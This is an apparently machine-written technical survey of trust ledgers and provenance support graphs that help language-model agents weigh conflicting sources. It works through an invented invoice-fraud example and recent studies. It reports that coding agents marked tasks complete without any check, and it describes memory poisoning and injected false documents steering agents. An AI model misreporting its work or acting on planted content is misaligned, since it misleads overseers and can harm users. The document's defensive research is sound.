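# Trust ledgers and identity-bound support graphs for weighing conflicting sources in automated decisions

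## The problem of conflicting sources and the terms used

A trust ledger records each input an automated agent receives, where it came from and how far the agent may rely on it. An identity-bound support graph connects the statements in those inputs to the evidence for them. It counts each authenticated party that supports a statement once, however many documents repeat the statement. An agent can use the ledger and the graph together to decide what to do when its inputs disagree. Most of these agents are programs built around a large language model. They read documents, call software tools, keep notes from one session to the next and exchange messages with other agents, and some of their resulting actions are hard to reverse.

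### The Harrow payment

In an invented example, a company's agent must pay an invoice from a supplier called Harrow and has five inputs relevant to which bank account should receive the money.

| Input | Account | How the agent comes to have it |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's own vendor record | 2207 | The buyer confirmed the number by telephone when it took Harrow on |
| An email from Harrow | 9915 | It arrived in the buyer's inbox |
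| The invoice | 9915 | It came attached to the email |
| A page on Harrow's website | 9915 | The agent fetched the page |
| A note in the agent's memory | 9915 | The agent wrote the note after reading the email |

An agent that counts documents finds four supporting account 9915 and one supporting 2207, so it pays 9915. But the invoice came with the email, and the memory note is the agent's paraphrase of that email. Harrow also runs its email and website from one administrator login, so a thief with that login could have sent the email and edited the page. The four documents may therefore have a single source. *GraphEcho* (2026) tests the effect of such repetition by giving an agent one piece of evidence in several forms and measuring whether its decision shifts.

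None of this shows that 9915 is fraudulent. Harrow may have changed banks, in which case the email, the invoice and the page are right and the buyer's record is out of date. A stolen login and an honest change of bank would leave the agent with the same five inputs, so rereading them will not settle which happened. In *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) study agents that pay invoices on evidence an attacker may have altered. Their central proof shows that if two different payments each fit the evidence, given how many parties the attacker might control, an agent that must never pay wrongly has to make neither payment.

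### Basic terms

A source is whatever supplies an input: a person, an organisation, a document, a sensor, a tool or another agent. A claim is one checkable statement taken from an input, such as "Harrow's account is 2207". Separating claims from inputs is useful because one input often contains claims of unequal standing. Harrow's invoice, for example, contains an amount and an account number. Pandey and colleagues check an invoiced amount against what the buyer authorised, which needs no vote among sources. They require an account to match the payee's name at the bank and to appear on a list that the buyer drew up when it took the supplier on.

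Provenance is the record of who produced an input, from what, when, and by which route it arrived. The route is called the channel, and it may be the user's own message, a tool call or a web page. Without its provenance, a note in an agent's memory looks like background knowledge. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) sketches how this happens in an agent with long-term memory. An untrusted document contains the claim that the user prefers to make data public. While consolidating its memory, the model condenses the claim into the user's profile. In a later session the agent tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly", though the user never did.

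A trust ledger records the provenance, type and reliability of every input. It is normally append-only, so the agent can add entries but cannot alter or delete old ones. In *MemLineage* (2026), for example, an entry lists its writer and parent entries, includes a trust level from 0 to 3 and ends with a digital signature. A typed entry is labelled as an observation, report, inference or instruction, so that different rules can apply to each kind. Harrow's email would go in as a report that the account is 9915, not as an observation, because the agent has observed only that an email arrived.

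The ledger is a list, and a support graph adds the relations between items. Its nodes are claims and pieces of evidence, and its links record which nodes support, contradict or derive from others. In the Harrow graph, the memory note derives from the email, and the claim for 9915 contradicts the claim for 2207. Following the derivation links backwards leads to an origin, the first item from which copies, summaries and quotations descend.

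A single compromise can affect items with different origins. Harrow's email and its web page are separate texts, but an attacker with one stolen login could alter both. A control domain is a party or system whose compromise lets an attacker alter everything that depends on it. Harrow's administrator login is one control domain, and the buyer's vendor database is another. Independent support is support from control domains that no single compromise can alter together. Each account number therefore has one independent source of support, and the four-to-one score becomes one to one.

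Resolving a tie like this requires something from outside the count. A trusted anchor is a reference fact or check that designers assume an attacker can't reach. The vendor record can serve as one, because the buyer confirmed 2207 by telephone before the disputed email existed. Pandey and colleagues list their anchors among the conditions of their guarantee, so the guarantee fails if an attacker can edit the vendor record. Where no anchor settles the matter, the agent can abstain, which means it doesn't act and passes the decision to a person or a further check. For Harrow, the further check is only a phone call to the supplier on a number the buyer already holds.

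### Four questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether an agent should "trust" an input may be asking whether the record is intact, who made the statement, whether that party has the authority to settle the matter, or whether the statement is true. Answering one of these questions helps little with the others.

The most mechanical question is whether a record is intact. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) works through the record of a human approval. Software puts the record into a standard form, computes a digest of it (a short fingerprint that changes if the record does) and anchors that digest outside the system. An auditor can then show that the stored record still matches the digest and that the digest existed by a certain time. This doesn't show whether the approver was right, so the model attaches to every such evidence claim a statement of what the claim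 does not establish. Similarly, a ledger can perfectly preserve an email from Harrow that was forged.

A digital signature shows the agent who wrote a message but little else. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) tabulates what each kind of evidence can support when agents of different organisations exchange messages. A sender's signature supports authorship but does not show that the message reached anyone. He and Yu add that an authenticated source may be dishonest or mistaken, or may depend on the same upstream source as the others. In the Harrow case, a thief with the administrator login could send mail that passes every check on the sender's domain.

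A source has authority over a question if it is allowed to settle it, and the agent's owner has to decide beforehand which sources have authority. Pandey and colleagues fix the operation, the transaction, the amount cap and the eligible sources from the user's instructions alone, before the agent reads any untrusted evidence. Otherwise, an attacker could write in the email that the buyer's vendor record is out of date and that the agent should confirm the new account on Harrow's website. An agent that followed those instructions would find that the website matched the email.

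Authority can also lapse. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on memory shared among several agents, gives the example of a booking confirmation that remains authentic and traceable after someone cancels the booking but no longer applies. The same would be true of the buyer's telephone confirmation of 2207 if Harrow had since closed that account.

None of these mechanisms determines what is true. The formal model of He and Yu allows no inference from "stored", "authenticated" or "supported" to "true", or from "unsupported" to "false". Designers can easily forget the second restriction. If Harrow really has changed banks, then 9915 is correct but poorly supported. An agent that waits for confirmation pays late, which is usually a much smaller loss than paying a thief.

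### Where the ideas come from

Much of the vocabulary of provenance comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines a general model with three core types. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a web page. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened. In these terms, the memory note is an entity generated by the activity of note-taking, derived from the email and attributed to the buyer's software. *PROV-DM* recommends provenance as a way to help web users judge what to trust when they find contradictory material.

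Their model, however, does not specify when one thing counts as derived from another. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, the model also has no relations for one statement supporting or contradicting another, because it records how things came about and does not compare what they contain. A support graph has to add both relations.

A second line of work applied provenance to automated decisions. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, proposed recording the whole pipeline around a decision, from its inputs through the decision itself to its later effects. They were worried about systems made of other systems, where people lose sight of data as it passes from one organisation to the next. Their main purpose was accountability, meaning establishing which person or organisation must answer for an outcome. A trust ledger can serve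 that purpose after a bad payment, but the agent can also use the record before paying, to decide whether to withhold the money.

Researchers who study language-model agents have taken up these ideas piecemeal. Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works, 24 of them from 2026, and found several names for the same object. A retrieved passage is "evidence" in work on attribution, "context" in work on retrieval systems, and a "taint source" in work on security. Researchers also ask different questions about the passage. Those who study attribution ask whether it supports a claim, while those who work on security ask whether it affected what the agent did. The survey distinguishes support from influence because a false item in memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. Harrow's memory note could well do so if the agent pays 9915 because it "remembers" the number.

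The links in such a graph also vary in quality. Software can log that the agent read the email, but whether the email supports a claim is always somebody's judgement. A person or a model may make that judgement afterwards, or the agent may simply assert it. Wang and colleagues rank the agent's own assertions as the weakest kind of link. They would report the accuracy of logged and judged links separately, because a single figure would mix a repeatable check with an opinion.

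The survey identifies three gaps. Few systems both record fine-grained provenance and use it for several purposes, such as verifying claims, blocking unsafe actions and supporting audits. None of the 25 entries in its benchmark catalogue tests the complete chain from source to action. System descriptions also rarely report protection against tampering, so a reader of the record has to trust whoever holds it. *MemLineage* is an exception, since it specifies a signature for every entry. The survey's findings deserve some caution because the reviewers assembled their collection by following citations outward from fifteen starting works, no independent second reader checked their coding, and 17 of the 71 works are preprints that had not passed peer review.

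Neither the designs nor their names are settled. No paper or standard appears to have introduced "typed trust ledger" or "identity-bound support graph", and both are best read as descriptions of a family of designs. He and Yu call their structure a typed provenance graph. *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2025) and *MoM* (2026) both use the term "provenance ledger". *Assay* (2026) has "content-addressed evidence graphs" for claims about software, in which every claim names the party that attests to it. *Revision-Bound Evidence Cuts* (2026) is close to the support graph in substance, because it counts a source only once within one displayed object, however many paths of support lead back to that source.

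The standards document whose name is closest to "trust ledger" is a 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* describes how to compute trust in parties from records of their dealings with each other, but not how to weigh one claim against another.

### The path of an input

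An input goes through five steps: record, rate, bind, link and decide. For example, before using anything in Harrow's email, the agent records it in the ledger as a report that arrived by email on a certain date. It then rates the entry by how reliable the email is for this kind of claim, since a supplier's email may be good evidence of a delivery date but poor evidence of a new bank account.

The next step is identity binding, which uses a check the attacker cannot forge to tie a claim to the party that made it and to the thing it is about. The agent can verify that the email came from Harrow's mail domain and concerns only Harrow's account, but it cannot verify that anyone in Harrow's finance department wrote it. The agent then adds the claim to the support graph, which groups the invoice and the memory note with the email, places the website in the same control domain, and shows that the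 vendor record contradicts all of them.

If the buyer's rule is that a new account number needs confirmation outside the supplier's own email and website, the agent abstains and a staff member phones Harrow. Harrow's answer is another input. If Harrow confirms 9915, the agent records the confirmation as a new entry. The entry for 2207 stays in the ledger, and a later entry marks the date it stopped applying.

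## How language models choose between sources when no record is kept

Without a ledger or a support graph, the Harrow agent has only five pieces of text in its context, the material available to a model when it answers. Some carry a date or a sender's name, and one might include a line about its reliability. Researchers test which of these features sway a model by writing conflicts whose right answer they know and changing one feature at a time.

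### Dates, warnings and forecasts

Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, using a "risk" value between 0 and 1. The model gets two sources about sixteen one-minute readings, usually a list of the readings and a short written summary, and predicts whether the next reading will be above or below 0.5. One source points to the right answer and the other to the wrong one. The test has four versions with 2,000 cases each.

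| Version | How the sources differ | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Format | One is numbers, the other prose | Qwen3 models favoured numbers; Llama and Mistral leaned towards prose |
| Date | The correct source covers a later period | Models mostly followed the later source |
| Reliability | The wrong source has half its readings missing, or a note about corrupted data | Most models lost more accuracy than in the date version |
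| Forecast | A forecasting tool wrongly contradicts the observations it analysed | Accuracy fell furthest, often to nearly zero for Qwen3 and Gemma when the observations came first |

The seven models were small, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. They were nearly always right when they saw only the correct source, so most of their errors came from choosing badly between the two sources. They also gave more weight to whatever came last in the prompt. The larger Qwen3 models did not consistently choose better than the smaller ones.

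The models followed dates more consistently than warnings about reliability, but the wording of the test may explain part of the difference. In the date version, the model is told that one source may be more recent. The prompt in the reliability version doesn't mention reliability, so the model has to notice the missing readings or the note by itself. Readings can also be accurate even when others are missing, so if eight of sixteen values remain and most are well below 0.5, they are still decent evidence that the next will be low. The result is therefore better evidence of what these models do by default than of what they could do with a clear warning.

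Following the later source was always correct in this test, but it could lead the Harrow agent to believe a thief's message, which will nearly always be newer than the genuine record it contradicts.

### Stated reliability

Models differ in how much a source's stated reliability affects their answers. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) asked four models multiple-choice questions, then repeated each question with a line saying a source "correct N% of the time" had chosen a particular wrong option. They counted how often a model that had first answered correctly switched to that option. As the stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, switching rose from 1.3% to 58.6% in Gemma 4 and from 2.6% to 20.3% in Claude Sonnet 4.6. It barely changed in GPT-5.4 (7.4% to 9.6%) or Qwen3-32B (27.3% to 25.9%).

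Switching answers can be reasonable when the source is right nine times in ten. Qwen3-32B's behavior is harder to defend, because it followed a source about as often when the source was usually wrong as when it was usually right. A title alone also had a large effect, though anyone can add one to an email. Across the four models, 41.1% of correct answers changed when the prompt attributed the wrong option to "a subject expert", against 12.5% when it attributed the same option to "most people". The researchers switched off extended reasoning where they could, so a model that works through the problem before answering might do better.

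Probability theory gives a benchmark for these figures. Suppose a question has four options and a source's wrong answers fall evenly on the three wrong ones. If the source is right with probability r, its hint should multiply the odds on the hinted option by 3r/(1 − r). At 90% the factor is 27. At 25%, or chance, it is 1, so the hint should change nothing. At 0% the hint rules the option out. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) finds that a Gemma and a Qwen model both moved substantially towards the hinted option at 25% and even at 0%. Both also moved further for a source declared 1% reliable than for one declared 5% reliable.

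Results are better on other tasks. In an experiment from *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), six models estimated the position of a marker from a noisy image and a sentence that gave a range. All six gave the image more weight in the conditions where an ideal statistical observer would. Five were also tested without an instruction to combine the sources, and in that test the slope of their weights against the ideal weights ranged from 0.21 to 0.71. A slope of 1 would mean the weights changed exactly as much as they should. Models can therefore respond sensibly to reliability, though usually too weakly, and success on one kind of task is weak evidence of success on another.

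### Labels for authority

A reliable source may still have no authority to settle a question. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models respect that distinction when they act. In each of 450 tasks, a model chooses a tool and its inputs, such as the recipient of an email. The researchers add one statement to the context, labeled either as a trusted current record or as an untrusted external note. They keep the statement, its position and the policy on which sources count the same, so a change in the action can be attributed to the label.

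The experiment used five open-weight models from the Qwen3, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families. The two labels led to different choices in 5.4% of cases when the added statement competed with the right answer, and in 1.7% when it supported the right answer. In the competing cases, relabelling the statement as untrusted changed 4.0% of choices from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong.

The models responded to the label, but they did not ignore the untrusted statement. Liao and colleagues measured a model's support for the right action in log-odds. A competing statement lowered that support by 2.08 when it was labeled trusted and by 1.10 when it was labeled untrusted. A model that fully obeyed the policy would have shown a drop near zero for the untrusted statement, so the untrusted label removed only about half of the statement's effect.

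The influence of unauthorised material can stay hidden while good evidence is present. In one task, a traveller authorised two bags, but an old preference in the context said four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When the researchers removed the current authorisation, the model chose four, and when they also removed the old preference, it went back to two. This pattern, in which unauthorised material seems to cause an error once a valid item is missing, appeared in 2.4% of comparisons. An agent could pay Harrow correctly for months, then follow its own memory note when the vendor database is down.

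Stating the policy in the prompt reduced errors from untrusted competing statements from 14.9% to 9.5%. Mistral's error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek's didn't improve. Errors from trusted competing statements also fell, and the models' sensitivity to the label hardly changed, which suggests the policy made them more careful in general without teaching them to filter by source. The percentages come from tasks that deliberately mix good and bad evidence, so they don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. The label was also only text in the prompt, and the test did not cover provenance from a real tool or memory system.

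### Searching among misleading documents

A research agent decides both what to read and what to believe. *DRNoise* (2026) tests both decisions with 100 questions whose answers the agent must piece together from business records. One question asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records lead to the right supplier, but no single document names it as the answer. The researchers then add one ordinary-looking article that names a different supplier, and leave everything else unchanged.

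| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

One document lowered the four capable models' scores by 66 to 88 percentage points. GPT-5.4's score also fell from 70% to 22% in a differently built research agent, so the effect doesn't depend on one piece of agent software.

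GPT-5.4's search logs show part of the reason. In every run with the false article, the agent retrieved both that article and at least one truthful record. But it made 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1, and it collected a complete chain of records in 16 runs instead of 45. Finding a direct answer seems to have ended the search early. The paper gives a simple worst case. Suppose an agent needs m more stages to refute a false claim, stops at each with probability s, and accepts the claim if it stops. Even if it never errs after finding the refutation, it will answer wrongly with probability 1 − (1 − s)^m, which is 67% for five stages and a 20% chance of stopping at each. A larger search budget wouldn't help, because the agent has already stopped.

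When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the records directly, it answered 100 of 100 questions correctly without the false article and 91 with it. Most of the errors the article caused therefore arose while the agent was gathering evidence. But in two of the three logs that the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer after retrieving the records that refuted it.

More specific instructions helped more. A general request to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100 in the runs used for these follow-up tests. Two more detailed prompts, which told the agent to distinguish summaries from underlying records, raised it to 67 and 64, but their writers knew what kind of false document to expect. When the false claim appeared in an ordinary trade article, the agent switched 84.0% of its answers. That share fell to 54.3% when the claim appeared in an anonymous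 forum post, but barely changed when it appeared in an official audit report, so the trade article was already persuasive enough. The test is hard by design because the false claim is always stated explicitly, while the true answer always has to be inferred. Replacing one chain of records with a direct, true report raised the score from 12 to 63.

### Trust that builds up over a run

Unlike a false document, which makes its claim in one place, a dishonest tool can behave well for several calls and cause harm later. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) built 1,970 episodes to study this in *Trust No Tool*. In each episode, an agent tries a tool three times and proposes a final action, which a checker must accept or reject. Harmful episodes look nearly the same as the safe ones matched to them. No single message need look suspicious, because the danger comes from the tool's earlier behavior combined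 with the agent's proposed action.

GPT-5.4, used as a checker without special training, accepted 22.2% of harmful actions and rejected 80.4% of harmless ones. Another model-based checker accepted everything. The researchers' method first turns the run into a short structured record, with counts of warnings, failed checks and mismatched identifiers alongside details of the proposed action. A small Mistral model trained on these records accepted 4.2% of harmful actions and rejected 5.0% of harmless ones.

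The record accounts for only part of that gain. With the same Llama model and the same training, replacing a plain transcript with the structured record reduced accepted harmful actions from 9.2% to 4.6%, but wrongly rejected harmless ones only from 20.7% to 18.8%. The record helped a model that had been trained to use it, whereas an untrained GPT-5.4 did no better with extracted features than with the full material. Even with training, a checker rejected 25.5% of harmless actions on unfamiliar tools. The episodes are also constructed, with a fixed number of trials and no attacker who adapts to the checker.

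### Newer models

Models change faster than the studies of them, and much of the evidence so far comes from small models or from GPT-5.4. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) compared 13 systems, including the newer GPT-6 Sol. In its invented scenarios, two observers disagree. One was right in seven of eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which observer had the better history and, in a separate request, which report it accepted. They then swapped the histories to see whether the choice changed. In related tests, they varied whether the reports rested on separate evidence and when the reported events happened.

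| Model | Identifies the better history | Effect of swapping histories | Effect of separate evidence | Effect of event time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 |

A single score for "source awareness" would hide several differences between models and between tasks. All five models could identify the better source, but Qwen3.8-27B never used that knowledge and GPT-6 Sol used it every time. Accepting the report with the better history is sensible if nothing else separates two reports, so GPT-6 Sol looks like a real improvement here. However, its choices barely changed with whether reports rested on separate evidence, a weakness that matters for repeated evidence of the kind GraphEcho tests. In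 a simpler comparison, where two speakers either shared one piece of evidence or had one each, that difference changed the same model's choices by 42.3 percentage points.

GPT-5.6-Luna shows a similar dependence on the task. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) degrades either the text or the image when the two conflict and measures which change affects the model's answers more. Image quality mattered more in questions about charts, and text quality mattered more in arithmetic.

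Newer models also don't reliably report that a conflict exists. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, documents that contradicted facts the models could demonstrably recall. Only about a third of the multiple-choice responses mentioned the conflict. Most often the model adopted the document's claim without mentioning the conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models noted it more often in their reasoning than in the answer the user would read. One possible remedy is to show the conflict to someone instead of settling it, but these models would need a prompt or a program to make them do that. They also had prior knowledge to compare with the document, whereas no model has learned Harrow's account number in training.

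### What a record could repair

A record can supply information that the model lacks or has lost. Software that receives Harrow's email can write the source label itself, so the label doesn't depend on the sender's wording. A list of the evidence behind each claim would show that the false article in *DRNoise* rests on no records, and the agent's software could keep the agent searching until it found some. Counts kept across a run would add up the small inconsistencies that Yan and colleagues found scattered over several tool calls.

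Zhang and colleagues tested almost directly the separate question of whether the model then uses the information. They gave three Qwen models the same facts in four forms: the original story, a plain restatement, a ledger organised by source, and the ledger with a rule for weighing evidence. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts raised the effect of source history from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Arranging them as a ledger added nothing, and the rule added 39.2 points. Qwen3.6-27B gained 9.0 points from the restatement, a statistically uncertain 4.2 from the ledger layout and 47.2 from the rule. The layout did make both 27B models about 10 points more sensitive to whether reports had separate origins. The 9B model ignored source history in every form.

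A ledger pasted into a prompt is therefore a weak safeguard by itself. Even with the rule, the two larger models reached only about 65 points, and nobody has shown that the gain carries over to other model families. All three models were right every time, though, when a trusted record stated the answer outright, so an agent that reads "Harrow confirmed 2207 by telephone today" will probably answer correctly. Until that call is made, having the payment software compare the account with the vendor record and hold the money if they differ is safer, because that check doesn't depend on how the model reads the ledger.

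## What a trust ledger records about each input

Before the agent uses anything in Harrow's email, its software has to record what arrived. *MemLineage*, a defence for the long-term memory of language-model agents, specifies each field of such a record. The table applies this format to the email and to the memory note the agent derived from it. Entry 1, not shown, is the buyer's vendor record. *MemLineage* has no field for type, so the type row follows He and Yu.

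| Field | Harrow's email | The agent's memory note |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
| Content | "Our new account is 9915" | "Harrow's account is 9915" |
| Type | Report | Interpretation |
| Writer | The buyer's mail software | The agent |
| Source hash | Fingerprint of the email | The same fingerprint |
| Context hash | Fingerprint of the agent's prompt at 09:14 | Fingerprint of its prompt at 09:20 |
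| Time of writing | 5 October, 09:14 | 5 October, 09:20 |
| Trust level | 3 (external) | 3 (inherited from entry 2) |
| Parents and weights | None | Entry 2, weight 0.9 |
| Nonce | A random number | Another random number |
| Signature | Made with the mail software's key | Made with the agent's key |

### What each field is for

Ordinary agent memory often keeps only the content of each input. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, describes how agents with no record of the source attribute facts to the wrong party and treat them as having authority they never had.

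Later entries use the identifier to refer to this one. The writer can be a user, an agent, a tool or an external party. Harrow has no signing key in the buyer's system, so the mail software writes and signs the entry. That signature shows only that the mail software stored this text.

The source hash is a fingerprint of the original data. An auditor who still has the email can use the hash to check that nobody edited the email after the software recorded it. The memory note has the same source hash because it comes from the same email, so a program can detect that the note adds no new evidence. The context hash is a fingerprint of the prompt the model received when it wrote the note. It stops anyone from later claiming that a different prompt produced the note, provided the company kept the real prompt, which can't be reconstructed from its hash.

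*MemLineage* records when the software wrote the entry, by the computer's clock. That time doesn't show when the claim was true, so He and Yu give each claim a validity interval. For 2207, the interval would start on the date of the telephone call.

The trust level is 0 for trusted material, 1 for entries derived from safe parents, 2 for entries derived from unsafe parents, and 3 for external material. The signature also covers this field, so an attacker who can edit the stored memory but has no key can't relabel the email as trusted without invalidating the signature. The nonce, a fresh random number, distinguishes otherwise identical entries.

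### Why the format must be unambiguous

A signature protects a string of bytes, so the software must first turn the record into bytes, a step called serialisation. If it only joins the writer's name to the content, two different records can produce the same bytes. The writer "agent:1" with the content "2207" gives "agent:12207", and so does the writer "agent:12" with the content "207". A signature made for one record would also be valid for the other, so an attacker could present either one as the signed record.

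The opposite problem arises when one record has several valid encodings. If two programs order the fields differently, they produce different bytes, and one program can reject a genuine signature made by the other. *MemLineage* avoids both problems with a canonical form of CBOR, a compact binary data format. This form fixes field order and the encoding of numbers and empty lists, so each record has exactly one sequence of bytes.

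### What happens when someone alters an old entry

Signatures protect entries one at a time. If an attacker deletes the vendor record, every remaining signature is still valid. A hash chain exposes the deletion by making each entry depend on all the earlier ones. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, use a chain to record the work of AI coding agents. It works like this:

1. The software serialises entry 1 and computes its hash.
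2. It joins that hash to the serialised entry 2 and computes the hash of the two together.
3. It joins the result to entry 3, and so on.

In symbols, hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where eᵢ is the serialised entry, ‖ means "joined to" and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Suppose someone changes 2207 to 9915 in entry 1 so that the buyer's record agrees with the email. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

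| Entry | Hash stored at the time | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vendor record | 4c1e | b07a |
| 2. Harrow's email | 91d3 | 2f58 |
| 3. Memory note | e6a0 | 70c9 |

Nobody changed entries 2 and 3, but their hashes no longer match either, and the first mismatch shows where the alteration begins. An attacker who controls the whole database could recompute and replace every hash, leaving a false but consistent history. To detect that, somebody has to keep a copy of the latest hash where the attacker can't reach it. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* makes the same point about organisations, saying that the evidence is weaker if one group runs the agents, the logs, the keys and the audit.

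*MemLineage* uses a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single root hash remains. In a tree of 1,024 entries, a program needs only ten other hashes to check that an entry belongs, whereas in a simple chain it has to work through the chain. To delete an entry, the system adds a marker that identifies the entry and records the reason.

Permanent records are awkward when the content is sensitive. Khan and Kumar K S examined 45 coding sessions and found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 of 102,233 raw records. Their software filters out such strings before writing to the ledger and stores no message text. A payment agent needs the text of Harrow's email, so it would have to keep the email elsewhere and put only a fingerprint of it in the ledger. He and Yu suggest, but have not built, a system that encrypts the evidence,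 destroys the key when the evidence must be removed, and marks the entry as unavailable.

Even an intact, signed chain can contain a forged email, and it can't show that an entry was never written. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* proposes measuring coverage as C = M/N, where N is the number of entries a rule requires and M is the number of those in the ledger. If the buyer requires a vendor lookup, an invoice and a confirmation call before paying a new account, and the call is missing, then C = 2/3. N has to come from the rule, because an estimate based on the ledger would omit the missing call and make coverage look complete.

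The protection also requires access to the log. *MemMark* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses copies of an agent's memory that have leaked or moved to another system without their logs. It embeds a hidden mark in how the memory changes over time.

### Stored, supported and asserted

The type of an entry determines what the agent may do with it. He and Yu define nine types in three groups.

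| Group | Types | Harrow example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Observed event, attributed report | The email, if its sender check passes |
| Derived | Fixed calculation, interpretation, recorded belief | The memory note |
| Unverified | Model's prior knowledge, unverified retrieval, probabilistic interpretation, hypothesis | The web page |

An entry never changes type. To give existing material a different type, the software creates a new entry that lists everything it depends on. A report can lead to an interpretation, and an interpretation can lead to a recorded belief if someone with the authority endorses it. But nothing that depends on an unverified item can become an observation or a report. For example, the agent's summary of Harrow's web page can't become an observation, however many times the agent summarises the page.

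Coding agents show why the distinction between report and observation matters. In the sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied, agents marked 322 tasks complete after editing files, but 186 of those tasks had no check between the edit and the mark, so their completion was only the agent's report. The agents also requested 3,548 file changes, and 40 never succeeded. A ledger that recorded every request as a change would include those 40. A payment agent needs the same separation between "I sent the money" and "the bank confirmed the transfer".

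He and Yu then separate three properties that ordinary memory systems don't distinguish. A claim is stored if it is in the agent's current memory. It is supported if its evidence meets a stated policy, for instance that the evidence is current, has not been withdrawn, and comes from enough separate origins. It is asserted when the agent states it to someone. Account 9915 is stored but may be unsupported. Account 2207 may be supported, but the agent shouldn't disclose it to a stranger. A model can also assert a claim that it invented and never stored.

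The release policy governs when the agent may assert what it has stored about itself, its user and the parties they deal with. A program breaks a draft reply into statements, looks up each one and marks it "supported", "unknown" or "unavailable", with flags for conflicting, out-of-date or restricted material. A statement can be sent if it matches a supported claim, includes any necessary qualification and suits the recipient. The program also checks whether the memory has changed since the model drafted the reply. If it has, the agent must draft again or, where the policy allows it, state the date of its information.

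Under such a policy, the Harrow agent couldn't write "Harrow's account is 9915" based on its note. It could write that it has no confirmed record of a new account, but not that Harrow hasn't changed accounts, because missing evidence doesn't make a claim false. The policy can also require the same reply whether a record is missing or restricted, since a refusal would reveal that the record exists.

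He and Yu tested the rules on 24 cases they wrote themselves: 19 statements that the agent should block or qualify, and five that it should allow.

| Rule | Unsafe statements released without qualification | Valid statements released |
|---|---|---|
| Release anything stored | 19 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Check the source label | 18 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Check type, support, time and recipient | 0 of 19 | 5 of 5 |

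The test shows that the program follows its rules, but it is weak evidence about real conversations. The program receives statements already in structured form, so it never has to find them in prose, which is probably the harder task. For example, "Now that Harrow has moved to 9915, shall I pay?" is a question, but it also contains the disputed claim that Harrow has moved to 9915. He and Yu also give no running costs for a working agent.

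Other designers have taken a similar approach. In *LEDGER* (2026), the model only proposes claims, and fixed rules determine what happens to them. *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, combines typed memory objects with an append-only event history.

### How trust passes to a summary

A summary of an untrusted page must not be trusted more than the page itself. Signatures alone can't enforce this, because the agent's signature on the summary is genuine. In He and Yu's example, an agent condensed an untrusted document into a false user preference, which would pass a signature check.

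*MemLineage* gives each new entry the worst trust level among the parents that strongly influenced it:

trust(c) = the largest trust(p) among parents p with w(p, c) > τ

Here c is the new entry, w(p, c) is a weight between 0 and 1 for how much parent p influenced it, and τ is a threshold. Suppose the agent wrote its note with the email (trust 3, weight 0.9) and the vendor record (trust 0, weight 0.5) in view, and τ is 0.3. Both weights exceed τ, so both parents count. The note gets level 3, the email's level, because the more trusted vendor record doesn't offset the less trusted email.

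An untrusted label provably survives any number of summaries as long as every link in the chain has a weight above τ. Whether the weights meet that condition depends on how they are assigned. The simplest method gives weight 1 to everything that was in the agent's context. It misses little, but it marks a note as untrusted even if the agent merely had an unrelated web page open. A second model can judge influence more precisely, though an attacker may be able to manipulate that model as well. Measuring attention inside the agent's model is another option, but only for open-weight models.

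Counterintuitively, a higher threshold τ gives less protection. The designers simulated a judge that gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 70% of the previous link's weight.

| Summaries since the untrusted page | Weight of the last link | Label survives at τ = 0.5 | At τ = 0.3 | At τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.63 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.44 | No | Yes | Yes |
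| 5 | 0.22 | No | No | Yes |

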